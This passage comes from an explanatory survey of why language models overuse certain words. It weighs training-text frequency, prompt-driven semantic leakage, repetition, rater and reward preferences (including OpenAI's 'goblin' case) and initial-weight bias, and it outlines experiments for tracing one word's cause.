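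Parikh compared the answers with overall word frequency, which may be the wrong count. "Potato" appears in many recipes, but a model's choice when it has to name a vegetable may depend more on how often each word appears as an example of a vegetable. The census did not measure this kind of co-occurrence.

"Serendipity" was the most common answer to "Pick a word", at 46 per cent, although it ranked 113th of the 122 answers by word frequency. Parikh traced the answer through the training of OLMo 3.1 32B. The base model never gave it in 199 valid answers. It made up 14 per cent of answers after instruction tuning, then fell to 2 per cent by the end of post-training. The word appeared in only 395 of the 2.15 million instruction-tuning examples, but some of these showed a model using a tool that returned random words, and the tool returned "serendipity" most often, 21 times. A rare word may therefore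 become a common answer because it appeared in a relevant context. The evidence is only suggestive, because Parikh did not retrain the model without those examples.

The smaller OLMo model and another pipeline never produced "serendipity" in the same test. For most categories, however, the preference already existed before post-training. When Parikh gave the base models a short list of each category's most popular answers, they ranked the overall favourite first in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, compared with 17 per cent by chance.

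Forced choices also depend on where each word appears in the question. *Failure to Mix* (2025) gave models 11 pairs of words and asked them to choose either word in a pair with equal probability. On average, the models chose a particular word from each pair 75.5 per cent of the time when it came first and 62.6 per cent when it came second. When asked to choose that word with 49 per cent probability, the models never chose it, even when it came first. The preference apparently affected their choices only when the requested probabilities were equal.

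*Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) describes a way to separate a preference for a word from the effects of order and labelling. Gemma 4 read two recommendations, one for "Agile" and one for "Waterfall", and then had to choose between them. The test had four versions, which varied the order of the recommendations and which one carried the label "Recent". Averaging the four results cancels those effects. If the results favour "Waterfall" by 1.5, 1.1, 0.1 and 0.5 nats, the preference for the word itself is 0.8 nats. A test of "mauve" against "lilac" would need the same precaution.

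A strong preference among equally good answers does not show how it arose. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, measured the probabilities that models gave to whole numbers from 1 to 30. Qwen3 4B gave 79 per cent of the probability to 17, whereas the larger Qwen3 8B gave 53 per cent to 15 and 47 per cent to 17. The researchers could shift these choices by changing a single value inside the network, but they leave open how training produced the preferences.

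### Why frequency is hard to isolate

Common words differ from rare ones in many ways that could affect a model's choices. They tend to be shorter, have more general meanings and fit more contexts. People also write more about things they like or use, so a word may be common because its subject is popular. Zajonc faced the same problem. Part of his evidence was that, in 154 pairs of opposites, the more favourable word tended to be more common. This could mean that exposure creates liking, or that people talk more about what they like.

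Tokenisation adds a further difficulty because rare words are more likely to take up several tokens. Both reward-model studies avoided this by scoring single tokens, but that leaves out many rare words, so the results mostly compare very common words with moderately common ones.

A language model can also appear to share people's judgements partly because both follow word frequency. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) examined whether words with high surprisal, meaning those a model gave low probability, are the ones people find novel in metaphors. Word frequency correlated more strongly with people's novelty ratings than with surprisal. The link between frequency and surprisal was strongest early in training, after about 268 million tokens in a model with 70 million parameters, and then weakened.

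Changing the training text gives stronger evidence than counting words in it. Nadkarni and colleagues, for example, switched pronouns in OLMo 2's pretraining. In *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026), tripling the frequency of one verb construction in fine-tuning text strengthened GPT-2's preference for it, while the preference barely changed for control verbs.

Researchers could adapt Zajonc's experiments with nonsense words to test for something closer to liking. They could invent colour names and randomly assign each one to appear 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 25 times in training text, always in sentences that express no opinion. They would then show the model pairs of these names and ask which colour is nicer and which is uglier. If more exposures made the model more likely to choose a name in answer to both questions, it would merely have become more likely to produce that name. If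 it became more likely to choose the name as the nicer colour and less likely to choose it as the uglier one, the result would resemble the effect Zajonc found in people.

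## Word habits that have other causes

A model can overuse "mauve" even if the word was not especially prominent in its training text. Something in the prompt may have suggested the colour, people who rated the model's answers may have favoured it, or the model's random starting weights may have tilted its predictions towards that token. These causes would differ in when the habit appears and what would remove it.

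### A word in the prompt brings up a related one

Given the opening "He likes yellow. He works as a", GPT-4o continued with "school bus driver". *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) calls this semantic leakage, where an irrelevant word in the prompt makes words with related meanings more likely in the answer.

To measure it, they wrote 109 test prompts and gave each one a control. The test prompt "He likes koalas. His favorite food is", for example, had the control "His favorite food is". GPT-4o completed the test prompt with "eucalyptus leaves", which koalas eat and people do not. For each pair, the researchers compared both answers with the word "koalas" and scored the pair as follows:

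- 1 if the answer to the test prompt was closer in meaning to "koalas"
- 0 if the answer to the control was closer
- 0.5 if they were equally close

The leak rate is the average score as a percentage. If the extra word had no influence, both answers would be equally likely to be closer, and the rate would be 50 per cent.

Gonen and colleagues found leakage in all 13 models, at rates ranging from 61.2 to 85.5 per cent across three automatic measures of similarity. The table gives the results for one measure, BERTScore, averaged over four temperatures.

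| Model | Pretrained only (%) | Post-trained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66.8 | 72.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 70.4 | 71.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 71.9 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.6 | 78.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.6 | 76.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | – | 74.3 |
| GPT-4 | – | 70.8 |
| GPT-4o | – | 76.9 |

The leak rate measures how often an answer moves towards the extra word, not how far. GPT-4o's rate of 76.9 per cent could mean that the word decided the answer on 54 per cent of prompts and had no effect on the rest, or that it slightly influenced the answers to nearly all of them. Two human judges put the post-trained Llama 3 70B model's rate at 66.7 per cent, somewhat below the 71.2 to 77.3 per cent given by the automatic measures.

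Guesses about what sort of person likes koalas don't fully explain the leakage. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested this with prompts about two people, such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". Henry's tastes reveal nothing about Michael's, yet all nine models still had leak rates above 50 per cent. Four of them leaked more than when both sentences were about the same person.

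Chen and colleagues also found that four pretrained models shifted towards "She" as the next word after "Someone walked past a cosmetics store", and towards "He" after a stereotypically male place or activity. On average, the odds of the stereotyped pronoun nearly doubled, a rise of 0.66 nats. When the person shopped at the store instead of walking past it, the rise was 0.81 nats. Merely mentioning the store therefore produced about four fifths of the effect.

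Even an instruction to avoid a subject can bring it into the answer. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, models almost never named a concept that the prompt prohibited, but their answers were still closer in meaning to that concept than answers to prompts that never mentioned it.

It is unclear whether larger models show more semantic leakage. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (2025) reports that leakage tended to rise with size among small Qwen2.5 models, although the second-largest model usually had the highest rate. *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (2025) reports the opposite trend in pretrained Llama models, whose leakage fell from 0.83 to 0.69 on one set of prompts as size increased.

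The model must have learned the link between koalas and eucalyptus in training, because the prompt does not mention eucalyptus. But the prompt determines whether that link affects the answer, and the prompt's influence ends with the conversation. Similarly, a model with no general preference for "mauve" might describe mauve curtains after a user mentions lavender. To distinguish this temporary effect from a lasting preference, a researcher can start a new conversation and remove every related word, including any in the system prompt (the hidden instructions a developer places before the user's message). A preference that comes from training text should still appear.

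### Repeated words in the same conversation

A word can also become more likely because it has already appeared in the conversation. Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, measured this in seven pretrained and eight post-trained models. They paired each of 21 ordinary words, including "horse", "salt" and "song", with four sentences that it could plausibly complete. "James had to see his doctor about his" can end in "rash", for example, but also "back" or "cough". Each model processed all four sentences and their endings in one prompt, with one, three or seven unrelated sentences between them.

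By the fourth sentence, the log-probability of the repeated word had risen by 2.11 to 4.12 nats in the pretrained models, which made the word 8 to 62 times as likely. In the post-trained models it rose by 0.61 to 1.85 nats, or about 2 to 6 times. The effect did not fade in the pretrained models when more sentences came in between, but it tended to fade in the post-trained ones.

These increases are far larger than the average rise of 2 per cent per token that Banaei and colleagues measured after one exposure in training. The two results come from very different tests, but they show that a few earlier mentions in a conversation could easily hide a small lasting preference.

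In another task, models classified 182 nouns as living or nonliving, and each noun appeared four times. Repetition made every pretrained model more confident in the right answer. It helped most post-trained models less, and it made two of them, Mistral 7B and the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, less confident. Much of the benefit came from the model's own earlier answers, which were still in the prompt. When Ren and Wang replaced those answers with dots, the average gain in the pretrained models fell to 0.70 nats, about 15 per cent of its former size, and seven of the eight post-trained models became less confident when a noun was repeated.

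In their news-feed experiment, Bouleimen and colleagues also found that repetition had opposite effects in different models. On a seven-point scale, it raised sentiment ratings by 0.70 points in Gemma 3 4B and 0.38 in Qwen2.5 7B, but lowered them by 0.32 in Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma's ratings rose on all four qualities, with the largest increase for truth. The other posts in the feed accounted for about as much of the variation in ratings as the statements did.

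Ren and Wang's work also suggests a way to recognise this cause from inside the model. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information forward from earlier in the text. They switched off the ten heads whose attention to a word's earlier appearances best predicted the effect of repetition. In the pretrained Llama 3 8B model, this cut the gain on the classification task from 6.89 to 2.62 nats, while switching off ten random heads left it at 6.12. A preference learned from training text should not depend on these heads in the same way, because a fresh prompt contains no earlier appearance to attend to, but nobody appears to have tested this.

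### "Delve" and the people who rate answers

Between 2020 and 2024, the frequency of "delves" in PubMed abstracts rose from 0.21 to 14.38 per million words. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 such word forms, including "intricate" and "underscores". The use of these words had jumped without any obvious scientific reason, and when ChatGPT-3.5 wrote abstracts for the same papers, it used them significantly more than human authors did.

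If training text explained the habit, the words should be common in that text. OpenAI has not published it, so Juzek and Ward checked likely sources, including Wikipedia, news and scientific abstracts. The words were far rarer there than in ChatGPT's writing. They also weren't especially common in any one variety of English, but most of those samples had only about a million words, too few to measure how often a word as rare as "delve" appears.

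Next, they tested two versions of Llama 2 7B on 10,000 human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewrites of them. They scored how well each model predicted each text, with lower scores meaning better prediction.

| Abstracts by | Pretrained Llama 2 | Post-trained Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.616 | 1.051 |
| ChatGPT | 1.633 | 0.886 |

The post-trained version of Llama predicted ChatGPT's abstracts better than the human ones, and the pretrained version did not. Post-training had apparently moved Llama towards ChatGPT's style. But that style involves much more than 21 words, so the comparison does not show how post-training affected the use of "delve".

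Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the first halves of 9,853 abstracts to the pretrained and post-trained versions of Llama 3.2 3B and counted the words in their continuations. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the pretrained model's text and 51.4 times in the post-trained model's. The verb "underscore" went from 4.3 to 124.9. Of 32 words that other researchers had described as overused by language models, 28 were on the paper's list of words that the post-trained model used more often.

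The exact ratios mean little for the rarest words, because 0.6 per million is only one or two appearances in the whole sample. The list also includes "radar", which the post-trained model used more because several of the abstracts were about radar. That is an effect of the prompt, and a single word count can mix it with another cause.

### How firm the rating evidence is

The comparison shows that the change happens during post-training, but not that people's ratings cause it. Juzek and Ward ran two experiments to test whether raters prefer these words.

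In the 2024 experiment, 201 people in India chose between abstracts with and without the 21 words. They showed no significant preference overall, but when an abstract had "delve" in its first sentence, they preferred the version without the word. By then, some may have recognised "delve" as a sign of ChatGPT. The researchers had also forced ChatGPT to include the words, which probably made some of the abstracts worse.

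In the 2025 experiment, the post-trained Llama model wrote hundreds of versions of each abstract. Researchers then paired versions of similar length, one with many of the words the model overused and one with few. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where technology companies often hire raters, and kept 4,039 ratings after excluding careless participants. The raters chose the version with more of these words 52.4 per cent of the time.

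This preference is small, and the evidence for it is weaker than it first appears. A simple test that treats every rating as independent gives a significant result (*p* below 0.01), but the ratings aren't independent, because each person rated up to 20 pairs from the same set of 30. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. Its published significance test compares the estimate of 52.4 per cent with zero, when it should be compared with 50 per cent, which would mean no preference. The published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the estimate is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50 per cent, below the usual threshold of about two.

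The experiment also provides no evidence about "delve" itself, because the researchers removed every version containing one of the best-known overused words. When the wordier version contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase in Llama, raters chose that version only 46.6 per cent of the time.

A slight preference could still have a large effect. Under the usual theory of training on ratings, a choice of 52.4 per cent against 47.6 corresponds to a difference in reward of

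ln (0.524 / 0.476) ≈ 0.096

Training then multiplies the odds of the preferred text over the other by *e* raised to the power of this difference divided by β, the strength of a penalty for moving away from the original model. The odds increase by a factor of 2.6 if β is 0.1 and about 120 if β is 0.02. The raters' preference can therefore have a large effect even if it is too weak for anyone to notice, as long as it is consistent.

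The main alternative explanation is the text used in post-training. The post-trained Llama had also gone through instruction tuning, and the written answers it trained on may have contained many of these words. Juzek and Ward consider this unlikely, but Parikh traced the rise of "serendipity" in OLMo to instruction tuning, which shows that this stage can create a word habit. Comparing saved copies of Llama from before and after each stage of post-training would settle the question. If ratings caused the habit, use of these words should jump when training on ratings begins, whereas if the written answers caused it, the jump should come during instruction tuning.

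On current evidence, post-training seems to have caused most of the overuse of "delve", and ratings probably contributed. If ratings did contribute, "delve" is not a neutral word, because its use was tied to approval.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) provides a clearer case, because the company could inspect its own training rewards. It traces the spread of a metaphor through several versions of ChatGPT. After GPT-5.1 launched, use of "goblin" rose by 175 per cent and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. Both rose further with GPT-5.4.

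The words were concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy", whose system prompt called for playful language. Nerdy answers made up 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin". On average, they therefore mentioned the word about 78 times as often as other answers.

The system prompt accounted for some of this, but it did not mention goblins. OpenAI's staff compared answers that contained the creature words with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality favoured the answers with those words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets they checked.

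The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt, where mentions grew by nearly the same proportion during training. This may be partly because OpenAI reused model-written answers as training text. A reward made "goblin" more common in those answers, and next-token training on them could then make it more common still. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the text used for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did.

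This is much better evidence that a reward caused the habit than any available for "delve", because OpenAI could examine the reward itself. It is still not a controlled experiment, because OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, and has not published a comparison of models trained with only one of those changes.

A researcher with access to a reward model can test for this cause by scoring pairs of answers that differ only in the word. If the word is neutral, replacing "mauve" with "lilac" should not change the average score. The replacement must be about as common as the original, since reward models tend to score common words higher.

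### Preferences before any training

*Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026) shows that a language model's predictions are unevenly spread over its vocabulary even before training, when its weights are random. The researchers fed random token sequences to untrained models with vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens and recorded which token had the highest logit at the end of each sequence.

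In a small model based on GPT-2, the most frequent winner came up 58.5 times as often as the most frequent token in a purely random draw. In a 1.2-billion-parameter version, one token won 10.2 per cent of the time on sequences of 1,024 tokens, compared with 0.002 per cent for each token under an even spread. The most frequent winner depended on the random seed. In the larger model, it was token 23,062 at every sequence length tested with seed 42, and token 20,694 with seed 43.

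The effect was far weaker in a small model based on Llama 2, where the leading token never won more than 0.09 per cent of the time, so model design evidently matters a great deal.

A transformer tends to give the same token the highest logit on any input because the hidden states of unrelated texts share a direction. The favoured token is the one whose output embedding best matches that direction. Each layer contains a small network that processes every position separately, using a function that treats positive and negative numbers differently. Li and colleagues found that this asymmetry pushes the hidden states of unrelated texts towards the shared direction. Attention then averages over positions, which strengthens whatever they have in common. In the small GPT-2 model, the average cosine similarity between the final hidden states of unrelated sequences was 0.46. It was 0.25 with the attention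 layers removed and almost zero with attention alone.

An untrained model can choose the same token very consistently and still spread its probability widely. If one token's logit is 2 above those of 50,000 others that are all equal, greedy decoding will choose it every time, even though its probability is only about 0.015 per cent.

Training removes most of this, because the predictions soon come to follow word frequency, as Michaelov and colleagues found. Li and colleagues looked for what remained by comparing the final hidden states of trained models with those of the same models before training. They used hidden states because training acts less directly on these than on the predicted tokens. The correlations were small and overlapped with those between unrelated models, but they were higher on average.

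After training on about 10 billion tokens, that trace was strong enough for a statistical test to match four models to their own starting weights (*p* below 0.01 in each case). But the researchers did not test whether a token that an untrained model favoured remained more likely in ordinary text, so their work does not show that the trace produces a word habit.

Training the same model from several seeds would separate the effect of the starting weights from that of exposure. A preference that comes from the text should appear with every seed, while one that comes from the starting weights should vary. Comparisons of existing models already suggest that starting weights do not explain many familiar habits. *Antislop* (2025) compares the writing of 67 AI models with a human baseline. "Flickered" was among the 120 most overused words in 98.5 per cent of the models, and "muttered" in 82.1 per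 cent. Random starting weights would be unlikely to produce the same preferences in so many models. The shared cause could be training text, ratings or the reuse of other models' writing, and the overlap does not show which.

### Diagnosing one overused word

Suppose a finished model gives "mauve" about 4.5 times the probability of "lilac" (a preference of 1.5 nats) across many prompts about colour, although people use the two words equally often in such contexts. The researcher first repeats the measurement in new conversations with no system prompt and no related words. If the preference disappears, the system prompt or the related words caused it. If it stays at 1.5 nats, the researcher has to look for another cause.

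The next step is to run the same prompts on copies of the model saved at different points in training. The prompts should be plain sentence openings, such as "The colour of the car was", because a pretrained model may not answer a question. In the simplest case, the preference appears all at once, and each cause would give a different pattern across these copies.

| Saved copy | Starting weights | Pretraining text | Instruction-tuning text | Ratings |
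|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pretrained (base) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| After instruction tuning | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| After training on ratings | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Real results will be less tidy. If the four copies show preferences of 0, 0.2, 1.4 and 1.5 nats, most of the preference arose during instruction tuning, where it grew by 1.2 nats.

Some of that growth may have nothing to do with "mauve". Post-training can widen every existing difference between words, much as a lower temperature does. The researcher can check this with other pairs of colours. If their differences grew by half on average, this general widening would have raised the original 0.2 nats to 0.3, which explains only 0.1 nats of the increase.

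To test whether the texts caused the rest, the researcher repeats instruction tuning from the base model, replacing every example that contains "mauve" with one of similar length and subject. In a comparison run, the researcher replaces the same number of examples that do not contain the word, to show the effect of changing the data at all. Each version needs several runs, as in Nadkarni and colleagues' experiments.

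| Instruction tuning | Preference for "mauve" (nats) |
|---|---|
| Original examples | 1.4 |
| Other examples replaced | 1.4 |
| Examples with "mauve" replaced | 0.4 |

In this case the texts account for 1.0 of the 1.2 nats. If the preference had stayed near 1.4 without them, the researcher would have to look for a less direct cause, such as examples about lavender or purple.

If the base model already had the preference, removing every text with the word from pretraining would reveal little about the cause, because a model that has never processed "mauve" will hardly ever write it. Removing half of those texts is more informative. If the word's probability is proportional to its frequency, the preference should fall by ln 2, or about 0.7 nats. If ratings later added to the preference, it should fall by about that much in both the base and finished models, and the gap between them should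 remain.

Retraining can show that the model learned the habit from a set of texts, but not why the word was in them. If an earlier model wrote the instruction-tuning examples, they may contain "mauve" because a reward had favoured it, as probably happened with "goblin" at OpenAI. Removing the examples would end the habit whether or not a reward was involved, so the researcher also needs to find out who or what wrote them and whether a reward had favoured the word in an earlier model.
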